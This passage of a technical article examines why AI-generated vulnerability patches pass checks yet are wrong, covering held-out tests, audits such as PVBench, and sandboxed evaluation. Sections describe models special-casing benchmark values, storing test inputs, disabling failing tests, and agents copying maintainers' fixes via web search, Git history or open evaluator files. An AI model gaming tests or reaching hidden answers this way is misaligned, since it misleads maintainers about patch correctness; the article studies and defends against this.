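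The error rate was about three times as high among the refined pairs (15 failures in 22) as among the original ones (50 in 229), but feedback didn't necessarily cause the difference. Only pairs that had failed at first went through refinement, and many of those bugs were presumably hard. Accepted patches for hard bugs are more often wrong even when every attempt is independent. To isolate the effect of feedback, Ahmed and colleagues would have needed to give the same 220 tasks an equal number of fresh attempts without it.

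The visible tests could also be wrong. By Ahmed and colleagues' figures, e-Otter++ writes a valid test for 63% of these tasks, or about 283 of the 449. If the tests for the 179 patches that passed everything were valid, at most 104 valid tests were left for the other tasks. So at least half of the 220 tests used in refinement were probably faulty. A model that fits its patch to a faulty test may abandon a correct fix, which could explain why two tasks went from solved to unsolved.

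Refinement still helped a little. Of the seven new Claude pairs that passed the held-out tests, one had a patch that was already correct. Subtracting that one and the two losses leaves a net gain of four tasks out of 449, while the number of accepted patches rose by 22.

Ahmed and colleagues also showed the models the project's own tests for each bug and held out only the regression tests. The share of passing patches that failed the held-out tests fell to 5.8% for Claude (13 of 223) and 11.3% for GPT-4o (22 of 194). Better visible tests must account for some of the improvement, but the held-out set was also weaker because it no longer included the tests most likely to expose a bad fix.

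### Evidence from longer searches

Refinement in that study lasted at most 15 rounds. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 evolutionary searches of 100 steps each in a data set called EvoTrace. Some tasks came from AtCoder, which runs programming contests and scores entries on both public and private tests. The searches used the public score, and Pelleriti and colleagues later computed the private score for 30 runs.

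In nine runs, both scores rose. In another nine, the public score rose while the private one fell, and in the remaining 12 the private score didn't change. (According to the main text, two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by the counts in the appendix, three did.) Six of the nine losses were comparatively small, at most 69 rating points, and the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. On the problem where ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points, another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606. There were too few runs to tell which system overfits least.

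The searches also wasted effort. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines that had already been deleted from an ancestor of the same program. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what earlier steps deleted. A repair search could do the same without revealing any more about the tests.

In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), Gallego examined how GPU kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics processor, overfit during a search for faster versions. Ten tasks came from scientific computing, in the suite he had introduced in *Metal-Sci* (2026), and 12 came from cryptography, in a new suite called Metal-ZK. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each proposed one new version at a time, and the search kept it if it scored higher than the current one. The score covered a few configurations, such as particular problem sizes. After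 the search, Gallego measured the winning kernel on a held-out configuration.

Of 53 kernels that had become at least 5% faster during the search, 16 (30%) failed to show that gain on the held-out configuration. Their causes differ:

| Cause | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Code tuned to the measured configurations, slow on others | 9 |
| Code that gives wrong results on other configurations | 2 |
| A method that suits only the sizes or kind of data in the search | 3 |
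| Nothing wrong, but no room to run faster on the held-out configuration | 2 |

One task had a parameter *d*, which was 2 in every configuration measured during the search. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for *d* = 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its response, and left slower code for other values. The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting version during the search, but only 0.90 times as fast on the held-out configuration, where *d* was 3.

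The instructions had forbidden hard-coding configuration values. The kernel technically complied because it read *d* at run time, but it then checked whether *d* was 2. A repair prompt that forbids special cases for the PoC could fail in the same way.

A reviewer could find that check by searching the code, but another kernel had no such check. Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine so that it ran 2.10 times as fast in the measured mode. The held-out mode used many more copies of the routine, which overloaded the processor's fast storage and slowed the kernel to 0.34 times its original speed. In ten rounds, the model never mentioned the held-out mode in its reasoning.

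Nobody had told the models to exploit the measurements, so ordinary selection was enough to produce these results. The 30% doesn't show how often a repair search would return a wrong patch, because only two of the 53 kernels gave wrong results. Gallego also ran each combination of task and model just once, on one type of chip. When he repeated three searches, one fast kernel did not reappear. Another search again produced a kernel that was slow on the held-out configuration, but for a different reason.

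Searching longer does not reliably remove the problem. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 programs from written specifications, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features separately, and the held-out tests combined them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows, and a held-out test would do both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones with each of the three search methods. The gap persisted as the searches continued, and in some settings it grew.

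These agents were writing whole programs, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about a patch of a few lines. The way Zhao and colleagues divided their tests is more useful here, because it checks whether a change works with the rest of the program.

A search can overfit to a collection of bugs as well as to the tests for a single bug. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes searches for a better vulnerability-repair scaffold. One resulting scaffold treated every flaw as an out-of-bounds read in text-decoding code, and another included a ready-made series of fixes for out-of-bounds writes. Anyone who tunes prompts or scaffolds on past bugs should therefore hold out whole bugs, because holding out some tests for each bug would not expose this overfitting.

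### Overfitting, reward hacking and leaked answers

Zhao and colleagues call their entire gap reward hacking. That makes the term too broad, since a database can fail on a combined query simply because the agent built it badly. By contrast, one of their agents wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs in a table instead of compiling programs. It is more useful to separate poor construction, stored test inputs and leaked answers, because they need different defences.

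| Problem | What happens | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The patch passes the checks but is not correct | A condition that blocks only the PoC's values | Held-out tests |
| Reward hacking | The score rises by a route the evaluator's author did not intend | A patch that disables a failing test | Scoring files that the search cannot change |
| Leaked answer | The model obtains the fix or the held-out tests | An agent that downloads the maintainers' patch | Restricted access to files and the network |

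The categories overlap. A patch that disables a test is usually overfitted too, because it passes without fixing the bug.

Reward hacking is especially harmful when a search builds new candidates from old ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a single hacked candidate with an inflated score can become the parent of many others and spread the hack through the population. In its system, Vesper, a second agent inspects the code of each candidate that passes, and suspected hacks cannot become parents. This limits the spread, but a false positive would also remove a good candidate from the search.

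A leaked answer often produces a correct patch, so held-out tests can't reveal it. It matters when people use past bugs to estimate how well a search will do on new ones. Le and colleagues observed three ways in which answers leaked to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- **Web search.** A flaw in xz, a compression package for Go, let an attacker make a function read unlimited input. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests, the last of which retrieved the maintainers' fix. Its own patch followed the same approach.
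- **Git history.** Git records a project's past versions. For a flaw in bluemonday, which removes dangerous code from web pages, the bug description mentioned an earlier issue. The agent looked up that issue in the history, found a commit with the change it needed, and copied it almost line for line.
- **File permissions.** For a crash in PHP, the agent could read the directory that held the evaluator's files. A configuration file there gave the location of the maintainers' patch, and the agent's edits were identical to it.

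Blocking one route to the fix may leave another open. An agent without a web-search tool can still download the fix if it has a command line and a network connection. Le and colleagues surveyed five benchmarks used with language-model agents, and none cut off the network itself. PatchAgent's tools give the model no command line or web access, but the copy of the source code it reads still contains the Git history.

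As Le and colleagues say, reading the history is not misconduct, since a human developer would do the same. For a newly reported bug, the history normally doesn't contain the fix, and an earlier repair of similar code may help. A maintainer can leave the history available for new bugs and remove it for trials on past ones.

The held-out tests can also leak through the instructions. In Gallego's study, three task descriptions accidentally named the held-out configuration. For one of these tasks, Gemini wrote a branch for exactly the values named. The kernel passed the held-out check, so it is not among the 16 failures.

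Gallego then ran the three tasks with and without the leaked details. Without them, all four branches that depended on the leak disappeared. On the held-out configuration, one GPT-5.5 kernel fell from 2.31 times the starting speed to 0.68 times. Most of the other kernels still did well, so the leak had inflated some results much more than others.

Hiding a held-out value from the search does not help if the model can guess it. In one search without the leak, GPT-5.5 still wrote code for the held-out setting because it was a standard size in cryptography. Two other held-out problem sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed overfitted kernels because the models had prepared only for powers of two. For a buffer overflow, a held-out input of 5,003 bytes may likewise be more informative than one of 4,096.

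### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out test begins to guide the search when it rejects a patch and the search then tries another patch on the same test. From then on, it works partly as a visible test, even if the model never reads it.

Suppose each wrong patch has a 10% chance of passing the held-out tests. If the search submits 20 wrong patches whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. That chance would be lower if patches shared the same mistake, but it could be higher if the search used each rejection to choose its next patch.

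Gallego gives a general limit on how far a reused test set can mislead. Suppose the set has *N* tests, drawn independently from the situations that matter. For a patch chosen without using them, the chance that its measured pass rate exceeds its true rate by *r* or more is at most

e^(−2*Nr*²)

This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. Now suppose the search has received *k* yes-or-no answers based on these tests. Different answers lead to different candidates, and there are at most 2^(*k* + 1) candidates that it could have produced along the way. The chance that the tests overrate any of them by *r* or more is therefore at most

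2^(*k* + 1) × e^(−2*Nr*²)

Setting this equal to an acceptable risk β and solving for *r* gives

*r* = √( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2*N*) )

With 100 tests and a 5% risk, *r* is 14 percentage points before the search receives any yes-or-no answers, 23 points after 10 answers and 60 points after 100. Detailed scores increase *r* much faster because each score carries more information than a yes or no.

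The formula gives a worst case, and an ordinary search may do much less damage. But Gallego also shows that even a few answers can inflate a score substantially. If 12 kinds of input are equally common in real use, a test set of 48 inputs will still by chance contain more of some kinds than others. The search arranges the kinds in six pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that does better on one kind and worse on the other, and is told whether the score rises. The answer shows which kind is more common in the test set, and the final program favours that kind in every pair.

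In real use, the gains and losses cancel out, so the program is no better than before, but its measured score in Gallego's simulation rises by about 14 points on a 100-point scale after six answers. The simulation assumes a deliberate strategy and large differences in performance between the kinds. The kernel searches reached similar results without a deliberate strategy because the models could read the configuration directly and write code for it.

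A maintainer's tests are rarely drawn independently from all possible inputs, so the formula can't guarantee that a patch is correct. It does show why a search can use more feedback from a large visible suite than from a small one before it overfits, and why a few held-out tests can reliably guide only a few decisions.

### Splitting the tests and separating the files

For a vulnerability, the following procedure keeps the final judgment separate from the search:

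1. **Divide the tests before the search starts.** Put attacking inputs and ordinary inputs in both groups. Keep near-identical tests together, since a held-out test that differs from a visible one only in a variable's name will catch very little. Where possible, let the held-out tests combine features that the visible tests check separately.

2. **Give the search enough to work with.** The original PoC and most regression tests should usually be visible. Smith and colleagues' older tools wrote worse patches when they had fewer tests to guide them. A readable PoC also helps the model, although in Le and colleagues' Go projects it helped patches stop the PoC much more than it helped them pass developer tests. Check the visible tests themselves, particularly if a language model wrote them.

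3. **Prepare a separate copy of the project.** Include the source code, build instructions and visible tests, but no held-out tests or known fix. Deleting a test from the current version is not enough if it remains in the Git history. A public regression test may also have been in the model's training data, so a new, unpublished test makes a better held-out test. Run the agent as an ordinary user with no network access, and download anything the build needs beforehand.

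4. **Score each patch in a clean environment.** Take only the source changes from the search and apply them to a fresh copy of the project. Restore the original test and build files, unless the fix really has to change one, in which case a person should inspect that change. *Harmony Harness* takes a similar precaution by restoring its scoring files after every edit. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* also recommends putting the scoring logic in a separate file that the model can't see, and checking that code outside the editable part has not changed.

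5. **Limit the feedback to the visible tests.** Compiler errors and visible test output can go back to the model. Held-out results must not influence its prompts, the choice of parents or the decision to continue searching.

6. **Choose one patch, then run the held-out tests.** If it passes, it can go on to review. If it fails and the search resumes, treat the failed tests as visible from then on and use fresh held-out tests for the next patch. If there are none, record how many patches have already faced the old set, and give a later pass less weight.

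The two environments then have access to different files:

| Files | Search environment | Evaluation environment |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Its own copy, which it can edit | A clean copy with the patch applied |
| Visible tests | Read only | The original versions |
| Held-out tests | No access | Access only after the search has chosen a patch |
| Scoring program and its records | No access | Full access |
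| Known fix, in a trial on a past bug | No access | Only if the evaluator needs it |

Separate containers can enforce this division if they don't share a directory that holds the evaluator's files. In the PHP leak, the agent only had to read a directory that the people running the evaluation had left open to it.

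## Measuring how many accepted fixes are wrong

A held-out test can expose a single bad patch. Finding out how often a search accepts bad patches takes many bugs, preferably past vulnerabilities for which the maintainers have already written developer tests. The audit then has four steps:

1. Run the search and accept patches by the ordinary checks: the build, the PoC and the regression tests.
2. Run a stronger check on every accepted patch. This is normally the developer test, which the search must not have seen.
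3. Divide the number of accepted patches that fail the stronger check by the number of accepted patches. This is the false discovery rate. Report both numbers along with the percentage.
4. Read a random sample of the patches by hand. Include some that failed the stronger check and some that passed, because the check can err in both directions.

Suppose a search makes 200 attempts and accepts 100 patches, of which 40 fail the developer tests. The false discovery rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%. This figure is more useful than the 20% obtained by dividing by all 200 attempts, because a maintainer never sees the attempts that the evaluator rejected.

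A reviewer then reads 20 of the 40 failures and finds that 4 are correct after all. The reviewer also reads 20 of the 60 passes and finds that 2 are wrong. Scaling these results to all 100 patches gives 32 wrong patches among the failures and 6 among the passes, for a corrected total of 38. This estimate is imprecise because the samples are so small: finding 2 wrong patches in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%.

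### PVBench

Yu and colleagues carried out a large audit of this kind with PVBench, a set of 209 vulnerabilities. They searched ten years of reports from 20 popular C and C++ projects for cases with a working build, a PoC, a test suite and a developer test. They left out fixes that also changed what the program could do, because the developer test might then check a feature the unpatched program never had.

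They tested two repair tools, PatchAgent and San2Patch, and the general coding agent SWE-agent. Each tool ran with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, both from spring 2025. Each of the six combinations made five attempts at every vulnerability, for 6,270 attempts in all.

| Tool | Model | Passed the PoC and regression tests | Of these, failed the developer test | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
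| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 350 | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 798 | 333 | 41.7% |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 215 | 49.8% |
| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 396 | 191 | 48.2% |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 98 | 32.3% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 150 | 63 | 42.0% |
| All | Both | 2,952 | 1,250 | 42.3% |

(The paper gives 41.3% for SWE-agent with GPT-4.1, but 63 out of 150 is 42.0%.)

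By the ordinary checks, 47.1% of the attempts succeeded. By the developer tests, only 27.1% did.

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 has the lowest false discovery rate, but this doesn't show that it writes more trustworthy patches. It had about a third as many accepted patches as PatchAgent with the same model. If SWE-agent's were mostly for easy bugs, that alone would lower its rate. A fairer comparison would use only the bugs for which both tools had accepted patches.

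The results also varied greatly from one vulnerability to another:

| Accepted patches for the vulnerability | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 6.70% |
| All passed the developer test | 65 | 31.10% |
| All failed the developer test | 59 | 28.24% |
| Some passed and some failed | 71 | 33.96% |

For 59 vulnerabilities, up to 30 attempts with three tools produced plausible patches but none that passed the developer test. These bugs resemble the hard ones in the invented collection, where a longer search mainly adds wrong patches. A maintainer who received several plausible patches for such a bug might be wrongly reassured by their number.

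Yu and colleagues conclude that success depends much more on the vulnerability than on the tool. The first three rows fit that conclusion. In the fourth row, which covers a third of the vulnerabilities, the difference in results may have come from the choice of tool or model, or from luck.

Because patches for the same bug tend to pass or fail together, 2,952 patches provide much less information than 2,952 separate bugs would. The margin of error on the 42.3% would be about 2 percentage points if every patch were independent, but roughly 7 points if all the patches for each bug had the same result, since only 195 bugs had any accepted patches. Anyone publishing a false discovery rate should therefore give the number of bugs as well as the number of patches.

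The type of flaw also mattered. Accepted patches for null pointers and for overflows of stack buffers, which hold a function's local data, often failed the developer tests. Yu and colleagues suggest that models apply the standard remedy for these flaws, a null check or a bounds check, without correcting the underlying mistake. Reachable assertions were the hardest flaws to repair, but their accepted patches passed more often than those for other flaws. This pass rate may overstate their quality, since a patch that deletes the assertion can pass the developer test.

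### Reading the patches

Yu and colleagues did not limit the last step to a sample. They compared all 2,952 accepted patches with the developers' own, first separately and then together until they agreed. They sorted the 1,250 failures into three categories:

| Category | Patches | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification violation | 680 | 54.4% | The patch changes the right place but breaks required behaviour, like the patch for PHP's `range` |
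| Incorrect root cause | 515 | 41.2% | The patch changes a different function from the developers' patch, like CPython's null check |
| Poor code practice | 55 | 4.4% | The patch changes the right place but relies on bad coding, like LLVM's overflow check |

These counts come from the paper's table. Its text gives 55.57% for the first category and 39.88% for the second, which does not match.

Most of the failed patches were in the right place, but the model lacked information about how the program should behave. Manuals and interface descriptions contain much of that information, so Yu and colleagues recommend giving repair tools access to them as well as to the code.

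They also sorted the 1,702 patches that passed the developer tests:

| Judgment | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the developers' patch | 1,266 | 74.4% |
| Correct, but harder to recognize as correct | 208 | 12.2% |
| Correct, but with a less efficient repair | 56 | 3.3% |
| Wrong, because it gets around a check | 172 | 10.1% |

The 172 wrong patches and the 1,250 failures total 1,422, or 48.2% of all accepted patches. Developer tests alone would have missed about one in eight of these 1,422.

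### Newer models

Le and colleagues tested whether newer models reduce the problem. They collected 112 bugs (25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust) from 84 projects. Three Claude models each tried once to fix each bug, all using the coding agent OpenCode. The agent received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the PoC.

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed the regression tests | Passed the developer tests | Stopped the PoC but failed the developer tests |
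|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

In Le and colleagues' results, the share of bugs with a patch that passed the developer tests rose by 16.9 percentage points from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, while the share with a patch that stopped the PoC rose by 12.5. This contradicts their description of the improvement on the developer tests as marginal and slower than the improvement on the PoC. They are right that a large gap remains, since a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the PoC still failed the developer tests.

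The false discovery rate fell by 11 points between the same two models. With one run per model and about 100 patches in each group, this drop could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise in developer-test passes.

In the last column, a patch counts as accepted if it stops the PoC, which is a looser rule than PVBench's. Six of Opus 4.7's patches failed the regression tests. Le and colleagues ran those tests again with the developer tests, so these six should have failed that run too. Rejecting them at the start would lower the false discovery rate to between 28% and 33%, depending on how many of them had stopped the PoC.

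Two further experiments with Sonnet 4.0 show how a change to the search can increase the number of accepted patches without making them more reliable. (The false discovery rates below assume that every patch passing the developer tests also stopped the PoC, which was true of all but one of the 734 results in the study.)

| Change | Bugs | PoC stopped, before and after | Developer tests passed, before and after | False discovery rate, before and after |
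|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding build and test instructions | 25 in C and C++ | 18 → 23 | 7 → 9 | 61% → 61% |
| Showing the PoC as a readable program | 62 in Go | 43 → 59 | 26 → 30 | 40% → 49% |
| Showing the PoC as an input file | 25 in C and C++ | 23 → 23 | 9 → 9 | 61% → 61% |

In Go, the readable PoC had become a visible test, so passing it was weaker evidence that a patch was correct. In C and C++, most PoCs were binary files from which the model could learn little, and the bug descriptions already included crash reports.

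This study and PVBench both found that roughly a third to a half of accepted patches fail developer tests. However, Shi and Xing worked on both studies, and each study used developer tests as the stronger check, so a flaw in that method would affect both results.

### Six complex vulnerabilities

In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), people judged patches by a different standard. 1Password sells password managers and other security products, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to security risks. It released the generated patches and its software, so others can check the results.

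The study used six open-source vulnerabilities, including flaws in the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. 1Password chose vulnerabilities whose fixes required changes in several places and were recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each produced 540 patches per vulnerability, 20 for every combination of nine prompts and three environments. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look up the existing fix, leaving 6,080 patches to analyse.

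| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability fixed, other behaviour preserved | 26.0% |
| Vulnerability fixed, unrelated behaviour changed | 20.1% |
| Vulnerability still present, new vulnerability added, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected clean fixes in more than 67% of cases. The share was 31% when the prompt contained only correct information and 15% when it contained incorrect information, so a maintainer who includes a guess about the cause in the prompt risks getting a worse patch.

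More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were fragile, meaning they blocked a route to the dangerous code without removing the danger. The vulnerability in Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, let user input reach a component that evaluates expressions and could run an attacker's code. Both models often patched this by neutralizing certain characters in the input. A proper fix replaces the component with a restricted one, so an attacker can't succeed by finding a character the patch overlooked.

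The 53.9% is a share of all analysed attempts, including any that a PoC or regression test would have rejected, so it is not a false discovery rate and can't be compared with PVBench's 42.3%. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. CyberScoop reported it as 47%, close to the sum of the first two rows, but described success as a fix that introduces no new problems.

Six vulnerabilities are also a small basis for a general conclusion, however many patches the models write for each, and results varied widely among the six. 1Password acknowledges criticism that its cost limits and default tool settings may have held the models back. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), claims that, by the research paper's own account, its grading missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. If so, the true share of clean fixes would be below 26%,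 and the paper's percentages would be unreliable.

An attempt and its validation cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a success rate of 26%, that is roughly $8 to $11 per clean fix. This excludes the cost of confirming which patches are clean, a task 1Password describes as substantial.

### What a failed developer test means

PVBench's 42.3% is the share of accepted patches that failed the developer tests, not the share that leave a program open to attack. All 1,250 failed patches had stopped the PoC, and some, like the patch for PHP's `range`, had removed the flaw but broken something else. Yu and colleagues did not count how many left the program exploitable.

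1Password's categories do separate these two kinds of failure. About 27% of the patches that were not clean fixes closed the vulnerability but changed other behaviour. That proportion does not apply to PVBench, because its ordinary checks had already removed every patch that failed to stop the PoC.

*SIExBench* (2026), a benchmark of flaws that expose sensitive information, similarly separates patches that leave the information exposed from patches that protect it but break the program. Across 18 configurations, patches that left the information exposed accounted for between 27.5% and 89.6% of failed attempts. The range is wide partly because some configurations often produced no patch. These are again shares of failed attempts, not of accepted patches, but they show that a single failure rate can obscure large differences in how configurations fail.

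A security patch that fails a developer test may still be worth installing during an attack if it closes the flaw. An audit should therefore try further attacks on each such patch, and report patches that fail to stop an attack separately from those that fail only the developer tests.

The measured false discovery rate can be too low when a maintainer's fix is incomplete, as in PyYAML, because the developer test may miss the same problem. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) gives two more examples, CVE-2012-0038, where the first fix was incomplete, and CVE-2018-7191, where a fix introduced a new defect. It warns that researchers often treat the code after a fix as free of vulnerabilities.

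### Tests that reject correct fixes

A developer test can also make the rate too high if it rejects correct fixes. *CVE-Bench*, a benchmark of 20 vulnerabilities from 18 Python projects, gives each task a security test that fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one. Those two results don't show that the test accepts every other correct fix.

Five of the security tests rejected valid alternative fixes. Repairing these tests raised the five models' success rates by 3 to 7 percentage points, according to the May 2026 correction in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but some differences between them became statistically significant.

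OpenAI found the same problem in SWE-bench Verified. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 tasks because models solved them inconsistently, then had experienced engineers review each one at least six times. Some tests accepted only a particular implementation, and others checked requirements missing from the issue description. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

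The 59.4% amounts to at least 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. That rate does not apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that models had trouble with, and faulty tests are a likely cause.

SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, adds requirements and interface details to the task descriptions so that a solver knows more of what the tests check. The SWE-bench Pro paper acknowledges that the tests can still reject valid alternatives. Wu and colleagues point out that the additions also change the task, since real bug reports rarely include such details.

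Developer tests for vulnerabilities can also reject correct patches, such as by requiring an exact error message, as the Exiv2 test does. PVBench sorts failures into three categories, but none covers a correct patch that the test wrongly rejected. Such a patch could be labeled "incorrect root cause" just because it fixes the vulnerability in another function.

Sometimes the test is sound but the evaluator records the wrong result. Le and colleagues found that test conflicts like the one in Fiber could affect up to 32% of the bugs in one run. Wu and colleagues describe an audit called UTBoost, which found mistakes in the software that reads SWE-bench's test logs. Correcting that software alone changed the results for 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified, two sets that overlap.

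Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, found a way to detect such errors without running anything. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly. If the whole fix lies inside the function the model rewrites, the copy should pass every test, so a recorded failure points to a fault in the evaluator.

Nafis applied this check to a published archive of patches for Defects4J, the collection of Java bugs. The archive recorded 10.7% of the exact copies as failures. On bugs for which both GPT-4 and a model called RepairLLaMA had produced exact copies, it recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Comparing the two models using these records would be unfair to GPT-4.

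Most of the other recorded failures were probably genuine. Nafis reran a random sample of 160 from the five model configurations with the most failed copies. Of the 152 that produced a clear result, 147 failed again. Evaluators can be right about most bad patches and still reject many good ones, so an audit should also run patches that ought to pass.

### Patches of unknown correctness

Reading patches by hand doesn't settle every case. Wu and colleagues report that 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgments per patch, and all five agreed on only 118. In another set, researchers had labelled 257 patches correct. Generated tests later raised doubts about 16 of those labels, of which ten were wrong and six were right.

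The PatchDiff study shows how much undecided patches can matter. Of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, 68 proved faulty when the researchers ran all the projects' developer tests. Generated tests showed that 260 of the 877 behaved differently from the developers' own patches, including 45 of the 68. The researchers then read 77 of the 260 and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often because nothing specified what the program should do with the tested input.

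The share of wrong patches in this sample depends on what happens to the undecided ones:

| Treatment of the 51 undecided patches | Share wrong |
|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22 of 77 (29%) |
| Leave them out | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| Count them as wrong | 73 of 77 (95%) |

None of these percentages applies to all 877 patches, because the sample came only from patches that had already looked suspicious.

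Wu and colleagues recommend reporting undecided patches as a separate group, with the reason for each doubt. They also want an audit to record which tests the search had seen, where the expected results came from, what actually ran, and how reviewers reached their decisions. The proposal draws on 33 earlier studies and technical reports, but nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions about patches.

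Nafis keeps the undecided patches in the calculation and works out the lowest and highest results they allow. The method compares two repair techniques, A and B, that each choose one patch per bug. Suppose they work on four bugs:

| Bug | A's patch | B's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | The same patch as B's | The same patch as A's |
| 3 | Unknown | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Unknown |

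Bug 2 can't contribute to the difference between the techniques. If A's unknown patch is wrong and B's is correct, the techniques tie. If A's is correct and B's is wrong, A fixes two more bugs than B. The difference is therefore between 0 and 2 bugs out of four. Nafis calls a comparison open if its range includes zero, as this one does, and decided otherwise.

More tests may decide whether A or B wins. If a test shows that B's patch for bug 4 is wrong, A wins whether or not its own patch for bug 3 is correct. But if a test shows that A's patch for bug 3 is wrong, a tie is still possible. Someone who can run only one more test should therefore run it on B's patch.

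Without bug 1, tests could not decide the comparison. Tests can only prove patches wrong, and the techniques would be tied even if tests refuted both unknown patches. Breaking the tie would require evidence that a patch is correct, such as a review or a proof that it is equivalent to the developers' fix. In general, testing can't decide a comparison if the techniques would tie when every unknown patch is counted as wrong.

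Nafis tested the method on 55,466 candidate patches for 488 Defects4J bugs, comparing a patch-selection program with 16 alternatives. Only 3.9% of the candidates had no label, but four of the 16 comparisons were undecided. Counting every unlabelled patch as wrong, a common convention, would have given the program three more wins that the evidence did not yet support. Three rounds of testing, totalling 34.7 hours of computing, could not settle one of the undecided comparisons because it was a tie. Rerunning copies of the developers' fix settled it in 0.8 hours by showing that some correct patches had been recorded as failures.

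The same approach gives a range for PVBench's false discovery rate. Yu and colleagues labeled 515 patches "incorrect root cause" based only on which function each patch changes. If those 515 are counted as unknown and all the other labels are correct, the other 735 failures and the 172 patches that got around a check make 907 wrong patches out of 2,952. The false discovery rate is then between 30.7%, if all 515 are correct, and 48.2%, if all are wrong. CPython's null check is one reason to doubt that all 515 are correct. Reading a random sample of them against each project's documentation would narrow the range.

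## Strengthening the checks

Developer tests for a bug are available only once the developers have fixed it, so a stronger check for a new bug report must come from another source, such as automatically generated inputs, further attacks or the old version of the program.

The value of a new check depends on how many correct patches it rejects as well as how many wrong ones. If a batch of 100 accepted patches contains 60 correct and 40 wrong, a check that rejects 80% of the wrong patches and 5% of the correct ones leaves 57 correct and 8 wrong. The false discovery rate falls from 40% to 8 out of 65, or about 12%. If the check rejected half of the correct patches instead, the rate would fall only to about 21%, and the maintainer would lose 30 good fixes.

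A second check with the same rates would bring the 12% down to about 3%, but only if its misses are unrelated to those of the first. If both checks miss the same eight patches, the second one achieves nothing. It therefore helps to combine methods that work in different ways.

### Knowing the right output

Generating new inputs is easy, since a computer can call the `get` function from the first example with thousands of arrays and positions in a second. It is harder to know what the program should do with each input. Testers call this the test oracle problem, where an oracle is any way to tell whether an output is right.

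A crash needs no expected output, because it is wrong whatever the right output would have been. The old program can supply expected outputs, but only for inputs it handled correctly. The three overfitted patches for `get` show how these two oracles complement each other:

| Wrong patch | Looking for bad memory accesses | Comparing with the old program |
|---|---|---|
| `i > 0` | Catches it on an empty array | Catches it at position 1 |
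| `i > 0`, plus a check for empty arrays | Misses it | Catches it at position 1 |
| A special case for position 3 of a three-element array | Catches it at position 4 of a four-element array | Misses it |

Both oracles miss the bad patch for PHP's `range` because the patched program returns an error on a call where the old program crashed. The expected output had to come from the manual.

### Fuzzing around the PoC

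A fuzzer starts with the PoC, changes it at random and runs each new input on the patched program. Building the program with AddressSanitizer turns more bad memory accesses into crashes. If an input crashes the patched program, running it on the unpatched program helps to explain why. A crash only in the patched version suggests that the patch introduced a new fault. A crash in both may mean that the patch is incomplete, or that the fuzzer has found an unrelated old bug.

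Fuzzing can catch a patch that blocks only the PoC's exact values, or one that enlarges a buffer without limiting what the program writes to it. It mostly takes machine time, about 17 hours on one machine for 100 patches at ten minutes each. Fuzzing also needs a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test, but the project will already have one if the flaw was found by fuzzing.

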